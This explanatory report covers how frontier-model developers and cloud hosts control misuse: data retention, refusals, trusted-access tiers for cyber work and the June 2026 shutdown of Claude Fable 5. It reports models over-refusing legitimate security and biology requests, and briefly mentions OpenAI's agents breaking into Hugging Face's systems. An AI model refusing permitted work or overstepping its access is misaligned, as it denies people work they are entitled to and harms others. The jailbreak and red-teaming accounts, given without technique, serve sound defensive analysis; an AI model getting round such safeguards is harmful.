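# Misuse of frontier AI models sold through APIs: access control, downstream mitigation and the companies in between

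## Where misuse can be stopped between the model and the person harmed

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, mostly reach the public as online services. The company that trains such a model (the model developer; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known) keeps the model's files private and sells access to its answers. Customers' software sends requests to the model and receives answers through an application programming interface, or API. Each request includes an API key, a secret string the service uses to identify and bill the customer. The exception is open-weight models, whose developers publish the files so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them.

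*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. Several companies usually stand between the model and the person harmed. Most of them could stop some misuse, though what each can do depends largely on what it knows.

### One request and the companies that carry it

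Suppose a student types a question into a study-help app. The app's maker is an application developer, a company that builds a product on someone else's model. Its server adds its own instructions to the student's text, attaches its API key and sends the request on. The request may go to an API reseller, which buys access to many models and resells it through a single account. The reseller may in turn forward it to a cloud host, a company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google that runs a developer's model on its own platform for its own customers. The model's answer travels back the same way. Many requests skip one or more of these companies, since an app's maker can buy access directly from OpenAI, for example.

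The application developer knows the student best, since it has a login, probably an email address, and perhaps a payment card. Companies further from the student know much less. OpenAI's customer is the app company, and the student's requests are just part of that company's traffic. OpenAI therefore recommends, but does not require, that application developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable code for each end user, scrambled so that it carries no personal information. OpenRouter, a reseller that offers many developers' models, includes such a code in the scrambled identity it sends onward. If the app supplies no code, all its users share one identity, and a block that one of them triggers can affect the whole account. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar gateway that passes the code along even when a cloud host serves the OpenAI or Anthropic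 model.

The code lets a model developer link one person's requests and block that person. It doesn't include a name, and a blocked student who opens a second account in the app may well get a new code. OpenAI asks application developers to prevent this, and only they are in a position to do so. Companies in this market therefore collect much less identifying information than a bank would. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) and found account identification and request tracing in production at all four, but described it as "not full regulatory KYC" ("know your customer", the banking term for identity checks).

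Every company a request passes through handles its text, though not all of them keep it, and the model developer may never see it. OpenAI keeps logs of prompts and answers for up to 30 days by default when a customer buys directly. Microsoft's documentation, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and Google Cloud's abuse-monitoring pages show that arrangements through a cloud host differ by host and by model. Anthropic's Claude is unusual on Microsoft's platform. According to Microsoft Learn, Microsoft manages identity and billing, while Anthropic runs the model on infrastructure it manages itself.

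| Route | Who keeps text for abuse checks | Does the model developer get the text? | Who holds the customer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI directly | OpenAI, up to 30 days | Yes | OpenAI |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft's platform | Microsoft, samples of flagged text | No | Microsoft |
| OpenAI's closed models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS, flagged text, up to 30 days | No | AWS |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock | AWS, all text, up to 30 days | No | AWS |
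| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | Google, all text, up to 30 days | Yes, the customer must agree to share it | Google |
| Claude on Microsoft's platform | Anthropic, for its most capable models | Yes | Microsoft |

The Google row is uncertain because Anthropic and Google describe the arrangement differently. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the retained text stays in Google's cloud, but Google tells customers that they must enable sharing with Anthropic. Both could be true if Anthropic's checks run inside Google's cloud.

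Anthropic says it keeps text because some attacks only become visible across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variants of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. An espionage or extortion campaign may also look harmless one message at a time. Many businesses nonetheless want zero data retention, under which the provider stores none of their requests or answers. OpenAI grants this only with prior approval, and makes the approved customer responsible for its own users' conduct. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that the usage policy and real-time filters still apply to customers with zero retention. However, the provider then has no stored record in which to look for patterns across requests.

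Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise announced in September 2026. Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic, which can be stored in the customer's own cloud account, and warnings go to the customer's staff without requiring human review at Anthropic. This works well when someone has stolen a bank's credentials, but less well when the customer itself is misusing the model, because the warnings then go to the wrong people.

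Any company that handles a request can refuse it. The application developer can filter what its users type, Microsoft checks prompts and answers against thresholds in real time, and model developers usually train their models to decline some requests. OpenAI may also delay the start of an answer to a user it suspects of misuse while it runs further checks.

Cutting off access is a blunter measure because it can affect a whole organisation. When an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns errors and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. If the organisation supplies a safety identifier for each user, OpenAI can block only the person responsible, though it cannot currently unblock the identifier afterwards. OpenAI may also temporarily revoke an entire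 organisation's access over suspicious cybersecurity activity if it has no safety identifiers to go by. Cloud hosts can act against their own customers. AWS emails the account holder with questions and may suspend customers who break its terms or fail to reply. These powers come from contracts, and companies may also have legal duties, such as those under the EU's AI Act.

### Two families of defence

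Access control means deciding who may use a model, and which requests it will answer, before the customer receives any output. It includes identity verification and access tiers. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Fable 5 generally but offers Claude Mythos 5 only to approved partners. The two share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Access control also includes refusals, whether they come from the model's training or from a separate filter. An output filter is a borderline case because it acts on text that already exists but that nobody outside the service has seen.

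Training a model to refuse dangerous requests also leads it to refuse some benign ones, as Clifford notes in *Preventing AI Misuse*. Users also find jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer requests it is meant to refuse. OpenAI cut rule-breaking responses by 82% in GPT-4, its 2023 model, but users had jailbroken it within 24 hours of release. In 2026, Ansari rated output filtering against attackers at three levels of capability in each of four roles, from model developer to end user. Ansari judged it adequate in two of the twelve combinations, partial in five and inadequate in five. The ratings are one researcher's judgement; a second rater checked only seven of the twenty mechanisms in the survey.

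Downstream mitigation covers any measure against misuse that acts after the model has produced its output, usually where someone receives or uses it. A mail service may check a sender's past behaviour in a reputation system before it delivers a message. A video platform may label a clip as AI-made. A supplier may screen orders for materials an attacker needs next, or a bank may hold an unusual transfer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) sorts such measures by timing. Avoidance inhibits the dangerous use even though the capability has spread, defence blocks or reduces the first harm once the use has happened, and remedy limits the damage that follows. In a fraud, the bank's hold would be a defence and a refund would be a remedy.

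*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) concentrates on keeping dangerous capabilities from bad actors. It also includes "societal readiness", which means using AI to harden society's defences so that an attacker who gets access still cannot do severe harm. For example, AI could help patch vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure quickly.

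Monitoring followed by a ban falls between the families. It relies on outputs, or at least attempts, so it cannot prevent the first misuse, but it can restrict access before the next one. In the usual sequence Clifford describes, a user whose requests the filter keeps blocking is flagged as high-risk, then may be warned, have their access reduced or be banned. A company can only detect patterns in text it keeps, so the reach of monitoring depends on the retention shown in the table above.

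### When restricting a capability is worth its cost

Anderljung and Hazell divide the path from intention to damage into stages, which they call the Misuse Chain. A misuser first needs capabilities, so society can change what capabilities exist and who has them. The misuse then causes harm, for example by exposing people to a fake image, and others can mitigate that harm. Afterwards, institutions can respond by punishing the perpetrator or changing the rules. For example, after a Harvard student sent an Idaho consultation 1,001 comments written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in 2019, the US government added tests to its comment portal to keep out bots, partly as a result.

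The paper's first stage, "modify capabilities", is wider than access control because it includes non-AI capabilities. Checks on who may buy the ingredients of a toxin therefore belong to this stage, even though they act after the model has answered and so count as downstream mitigation in the sense above. The paper sorts measures by how far the misuser has progressed, whereas the split between access and downstream sorts them by whether they act before or after the model's output.

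Restrictions nearly always hinder good uses along with bad ones, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. To weigh it they multiply two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

The paper's prose defines the second ratio the other way up, but the equation, in which higher is better, fits the argument. The product is the harm an intervention prevents divided by the legitimate value it destroys, so an intervention is worth having if the product is above 1, leaving aside the cost of building it and its effect on privacy.

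Whether a filter is worth using can depend on how many legitimate requests it blocks. Suppose there is one misuse per 10,000 legitimate requests, and each misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as a legitimate request does good. The Value Ratio is then 0.1, meaning the model does ten times as much good as harm. A filter that blocks 90% of misuses and 1% of legitimate requests has a Targetedness Ratio of 90, and the product of the two ratios is 9. If the filter instead blocks 10% of legitimate requests, the product drops to 0.9 and the filter does slightly more harm than good. Real detectors can have much lower Targetedness Ratios. Anderljung and Hazell cite an OpenAI classifier for AI-written text that caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, a ratio of about 3.

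They argue that early restrictions tend to perform badly because those who act later know more. A question about how to break into a network may come from a criminal or from the security staff who run it, and the model often cannot tell which, so safety is said not to be a property of a model. They therefore favour restricting capabilities mainly where later defences are too weak, where the potential harm is very large, or where the restriction barely affects legitimate users. The last condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because a developer can log outputs or watermark them (hide a detectable signal in them) without refusing anyone. Both measures also make the later stages work better.

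The paper's hardest case is toxins. In 2021 two researchers reversed the toxicity setting of the machine-learning drug discovery system MegaSyn, and within hours they had used a 2015 MacBook to generate over 40,000 toxin designs, some with a predicted lethality above that of known chemical weapons such as VX. A chemical attack does severe harm and is difficult to mitigate, so Anderljung and Hazell favour putting such models behind an API with a toxicity filter and an approval process for legitimate researchers. But the two researchers built MegaSyn from public data and software, so a determined group could do the same. Anderljung and Hazell accept this but think it is still better if fewer people have the capability, and that controls on chemical synthesis probably matter more. For spear phishing, fraudulent messages tailored to one victim, they lean towards downstream defences, because a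 filter can hardly tell such a message from marketing. The most effective defences may be those that screen incoming mail, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### A simple model of the two defences

The MegaSyn problem is substitution, a blocked misuser turning to another source such as an open-weight model or an unauthorised reseller. A small formula shows how much hangs on it:

**Harm = N × (1 − g(1 − s)) × (1 − d) × L**

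Suppose there are N attempts at misuse. Access control stops a share g of them, but a share s of those stopped find a substitute. This leaves N(1 − g) attempts that get past access control and another N × g × s that continue through a substitute, for a total of N × (1 − g(1 − s)). Downstream defences stop a share d of these, so a share 1 − d succeed, each causing a loss L.

Take N = 1,000, g = 0.9, s = 0.5 and d = 0.9. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real case.

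- With access control alone, 100 attempts pass and 450 of the 900 stopped find a substitute, which makes 550 successes.
- With downstream defence alone, 100 succeed.
- With both, 55 succeed.

Both defences stop nine in ten of the attempts that reach them, but access control leaves more than five times as many successes as the downstream defence. The difference comes entirely from s, the share of blocked users who find a substitute. If nobody could find one, both defences would leave 100 successes, and if everybody could, access control would achieve nothing. At s = 0.5, even perfect access control stops only half the attempts, so any downstream defence that stops more than half is better.

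Much of the disagreement over access control is therefore about the size of s. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) treats s as high, or soon to be, arguing that access controls "fall apart once models become widely available" and that restricting individual deployments does little for the system as a whole. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), on synthetic images, likewise notes that running an open-weight model locally removes the hosted service's account controls. Anderljung and Hazell's reply on toxins is, in effect, that s is below 1 and that this is enough where L is enormous. In the worked example, adding access control to a good downstream defence prevents 45 successes, which hardly matters for spam but would justify a great deal of inconvenience for chemical attacks.

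In the formula, the two defences are independent, so d is the same for everyone who gets past the gate. But people who can get around a refusal are probably also better than average at getting past a spam filter, which would lower d for the attempts that remain. Logs and watermarks have the opposite effect, because an output that has passed through a monitored service is easier to trace than one from a private copy.

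It also assumes that a substitute works as well as the original, which is often untrue. Developers that sell only through APIs generally release more powerful models than those that publish weights, so a blocked misuser may end up with a weaker tool and must spend time finding it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) builds its "uplift model" around such effort. A developer estimates the risk if it never deployed its assistant and the risk with the assistant and its safeguards in place, then takes the difference. The second estimate uses the time a would-be attacker must spend looking for holes in the safeguards. The harm formula has no such baseline, so it counts all 55 successes even though some would have happened with no AI at all. It also holds N fixed, although the prospect of a ban might put some people off trying.

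The formula leaves out the loss from false refusals. If legitimate users make U requests, access control wrongly refuses a share f of them, and each refusal loses v in value, the total loss is U × f × v. If the example also includes a million legitimate requests, with f at 1%, access control wrongly refuses 10,000 of them. When access control is the only defence, it prevents 450 successes, which is about 22 false refusals for each success prevented. With the downstream defence already in place, it prevents only 45, or about 222 false refusals for each. This illustrates Anderljung and Hazell's first condition, since access control with the same error rate is much less worthwhile when a later defence already works. Downstream defences also make such mistakes, as when a spam filter catches a job offer, and a full account would count those losses in the same way.

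## Identity checks for access to cyber-capable models

False refusals are especially harmful in computer security, because defenders and attackers look for the same things. Most software contains vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can use to break in by writing code called an exploit. The software's owner wants to find the flaw first and release a patch, and may also want a working exploit to confirm that the flaw is serious and that the patch has closed it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code". Either side could make this request, so refusing it means guessing the user's intent.

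Explaining a request to the model may make a refusal more likely. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,390 requests that students typed during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, so every refusal was a mistake. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing weak points before an attack) and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none of those about reading logs.

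Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, for example by saying they were on the defending team, and 11.6% of other requests. Students might have explained themselves more often when making harder requests, so the researchers reworded the prompts to remove the claim, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. They suggest that models may have learned to treat such claims as a trick because attackers make them too. A model cannot check the claim, so some suspicion is reasonable.

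The 12.2% figure should be read with caution because the researchers detected refusals by matching patterns in the text and counted vague, generic advice as a refusal. The study also included no requests from real attackers, so it doesn't show how much misuse the same caution would have stopped. The models tested are old, but the problem persists. A writer for AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to help explain a malicious install script that targeted Claude Code users. The tool blocked the request and linked to a form for verified security professionals.

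*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes ignoring stated intent and judging a request by what the answer would contribute to an attack, how much it would help defenders and how often legitimate users need it, among other things. This should make refusals more consistent, but an attacker and a defender who ask for the same thing would still get the same answer. Identity checks add information that the prompt lacks, so a developer can be strict with strangers and more permissive with people it has vetted.

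### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's first identity checks, introduced in April 2025, verified organisations that use its API and had little to do with security work. IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts* reports that someone had to show a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This slows down a banned customer returning under a new company name. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the verification a "baby step" because criminals can hijack the credentials of a verified account.

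Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI started on 5 February 2026, let individuals who verified their identity use its new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, with fewer blocks. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and had added classifiers that automatically look for suspicious activity. It acknowledged that these classifiers might get in the way of ordinary security work. According to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Willison, 2026), the check used a photo of a government ID, which a company named Persona processed. Stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission remained forbidden.

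OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, published on 14 April 2026, announced new tiers and an expansion of the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. Customers in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that declines fewer requests for legitimate security work. It could also analyse compiled programs without their source code, which helps with suspected malware. OpenAI first offered the model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

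A week after Anthropic gave its strongest security model to a chosen group, OpenAI's Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Willison thought the two approaches were not particularly different, because OpenAI's best tools also required an extra application.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses across access tiers. OpenAI asked for a working exploit for a flaw that was already public. An ordinary GPT-5.5 account got a warning or an offer of safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and its documentation. OpenAI then asked for a test against a live internet address. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined, while the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber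 built the tool and tried it on a local test system. Nothing in the request established who owned the address, so preventing misuse at that tier depends almost entirely on vetting the user. OpenAI also said that this first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so it was mainly restricting access to a model that would answer more requests.

By August OpenAI had two tiers within Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders. Daybreak Blue removes the separate filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI recommends it for most defenders. The model's own trained refusals remain. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specifically for security work, and it needs separate approval. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares them on an internal set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together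 or bypassing a login:

| Model and access | Share of advanced requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Verification at the lower tier made almost no difference for this kind of work. The test contains only advanced requests, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday tasks such as reviewing code. In the same test, the earlier specialist model refused more than four in ten requests even from people OpenAI had vetted for this work.

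GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI at first limited Astra's use for advanced security work to a group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Information about a user can therefore lead a model to refuse more requests as well as fewer.

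### Anthropic's invited partners

Anthropic began by choosing the defenders itself. *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. It had no plans to release the model generally. One of the model's early finds was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. The maintainers have fixed the flaw.

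On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect over 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water and healthcare among the new sectors. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

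In its progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

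Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model rated 6,202 of its findings as serious, meaning high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of these and confirmed 90.6% as real flaws and 62.4% as serious ones. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 (about 14%).

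In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the well-known security writer Bruce Schneier pointed to the low number of patches and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic's defence of withholding them is reasonable, since describing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. On the patches, Anthropic said that maintainers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, that this period had not ended, and that it might have missed some fixes. But it conceded that the low number also reflected a real problem. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

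Other tools have better repair figures. Companies used Claude Security, which then ran on the generally available Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They patched so many largely because they were fixing their own code. OpenAI said in April that its scanning product, Codex Security, had contributed to over 3,000 fixes of critical or high-severity flaws. These figures are good evidence that AI helps defenders, but weaker evidence that defenders need a restricted model. The case for restricted models rests more on discoveries such as the two linked flaws that OpenAI found with GPT-5.6-Cyber in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI reported them to Google, which issued a fix.

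Anthropic has since moved from invitations towards applications. In June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with protections that pass some risky security requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, the version with some of those protections lifted, went first to Glasswing partners, though a US government directive soon suspended access to both. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and moved the Glasswing members to the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

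| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None, reviewed with the US government |

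All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, the newest model in the line. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes it as available to vetted organisations, but the programme's rules also admit individuals to Defense Access. So an independent researcher with a passport can apply for a successor to the model that only about 50 organisations had in April. The researcher can use it for fewer purposes, because the safeguards vary by tier. Anthropic prohibits some uses in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system so that nobody can use it.

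### Who gets left out

The published rules show which defenders are likely to struggle to get access, though not how many have been turned away. A penetration tester who works alone, attacking clients' systems with their permission to find weaknesses, cannot get Anthropic's Red Team Access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certifications and evidence of recent work. These requirements are a sensible way to tell real firms from fronts, but they favour established firms. OpenAI is more open to individuals, who can get either Daybreak tier if approved.

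Defenders outside the United States face extra uncertainty. A European team that tests power grids would have to apply for Specialized Access, which Anthropic reviews together with the US government. OpenAI's 2025 organisation check accepted IDs only from supported countries. Glasswing included organisations outside the United States, but most participants joined by invitation. In June, when it had admitted around 200 organisations, Anthropic estimated that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced security tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described a new power centre in which AI companies help decide which defenders can use the best models.

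### When the vetted customer has customers

Identity checks work best when the person who passes the check is also the person using the model. In its April announcement, OpenAI warned that permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention, particularly for customers who reach its models through third-party platforms, where OpenAI may see less of "the user, the environment, or the purpose of the request". Trusted Access relies on this information. Without it, OpenAI might know that a security company had passed its checks but not which of the company's clients had asked for an exploit, or whose system the exploit was for.

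Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires data retention by default. Customers who already have an exemption may use the programme without retention only for internal work. On AWS's Bedrock, only customers with such an exemption currently have access. Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of automated safety warnings that the programme normally requires.

Anthropic's approval covers a company's own systems, and the company must apply again to serve clients. With that second approval, a security firm can use Claude for a client if the firm's staff run the model and review the finished work, which is all the client receives. The firm can also apply to sell a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model freely, and it may remove a firm that serves customers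 without permission. OpenAI has also let companies such as CrowdStrike and Cisco build its models into security products and managed services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Vetted accounts are also worth stealing, and people already buy and sell verified accounts. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys, small physical devices that make a stolen password useless on its own. Anthropic requires customers with Defense Access to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived keys. These rules reduce the damage from a leak, but they don't help against a vetted employee who misuses the access.

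### How long a head start lasts

Neither company expects to keep these capabilities away from attackers permanently. Anthropic predicted in June that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. In the earlier formula, s, the share of blocked users who find a substitute, starts low and rises as equivalent open-weight models appear. The argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders time to repair software.

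The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, calls this interval "preparation time". The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI's 2026 analysis put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability, down from six to ten months. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts the gap at six to seven months in October, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch uses different tests, so the two figures don't show that the gap has widened again.

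If open-weight models lag Mythos Preview by four to seven months, they would have matched it between August and November 2026. An organisation that joined Glasswing in early June had already lost about two months of that lead. Slow vetting therefore shortens the lead even for defenders who are eventually approved.

The lead also has to cover the whole repair. Anthropic says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, but in May that average could only include flaws that had already been patched, so it is probably too low. It is then customary to wait around 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can update, which brings the total to about two months in the good case. If the patch takes the full 90 days, the total is about four and a half months, which uses up most or all of the lead. Confirming the flaw and waiting in a maintainer's queue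 add to this. In May Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to anyone.

A head start for defenders can still have lasting value after attackers catch up, because a better model can't reopen a flaw that a user has already patched. Defenders gain much less if they use the lead only to find flaws. When maintainers can't keep up with the reports they already have, a more capable model for finding flaws adds little, while help with writing and testing patches could add a lot. Anthropic seems to have reached the same conclusion, since it said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

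There is also some dispute over whether the restricted models are far enough ahead to matter. Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. AISI's results suggest otherwise, at least for April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. But OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale about two weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing. OpenAI then had to rely on safeguards to prevent misuse, where Anthropic had relied on limiting access to selected users, so defenders' head start over attackers depended on how well those safeguards worked.

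Open-weight models also help defenders, including those who never passed anyone's checks. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's own agents broke into its systems, an attack that no check on customers would have prevented. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies in the same article that a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware crew can. A hospital mostly runs other companies' software, so a head start for defenders helps it only if those companies had access early enough to fix their products and the hospital installs the updates.

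## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Until June 2026, Anthropic offered its strongest class of model only to invited organisations. On 9 June it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and gave the invited partners the less restricted version, Mythos 5. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks.

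### Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers that check both requests and answers. According to Anthropic, the classifiers at launch covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). Users were notified when a classifier passed their request to Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of security skills, because the classifiers kept passing the tasks to Opus 4.8.

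Any given classifier can miss fewer dangerous requests only by blocking more harmless ones. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than any earlier model, deliberately blocking many requests that were probably harmless. Security professionals noticed at once, and SC Media reported that Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, complained that the model refused even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. The biology filter was even stricter, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that it blocked almost all biology queries at launch.

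In July Anthropic published the boundaries it intended for security requests:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, developing malware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, block a large share as a precaution |
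| Benign use | Debugging, patching, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule with these two models so that it could review past traffic and shut down attacks that got past the classifiers. It promised not to train models on the stored text and to log every time a person viewed it.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak gets a model to do one thing it is meant to refuse. A universal jailbreak gets it to do a whole class of such things, almost as if it had no safeguards in that area. Breaking into a company's network takes many steps, and someone with a narrow jailbreak still needs other help for most of them.

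Some narrow jailbreaks don't produce anything dangerous. Fable 5's classifiers block many harmless requests because of the safety margin, and a trick that gets the model to answer one of them is technically a jailbreak. Anthropic calls such cases minor and said at the end of June that every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then was of this kind.

Before the launch, Anthropic paid outside researchers to attack the classifiers, and they found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. AISI, the UK government's testing body, made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said it probably could not prevent universal jailbreaks altogether, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect an attacker before the attack spread.

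### Amazon's report and the directive

Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and sells Claude to its own cloud customers. In the days after the launch, its researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws when its safeguards should have prevented it. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so that day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every lab's frontier models.

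According to GeekWire, The Information first reported Jassy's calls, and the Wall Street Journal then reported what he had told Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), citing its own sources, added that at least five other companies had also called officials. These accounts rely on unnamed sources. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later confirmed that the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers. It remains unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

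The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat.

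The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get government approval before any user abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could use either model, and it threatened civil and criminal penalties. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

### Why an order about nationality shut out everyone

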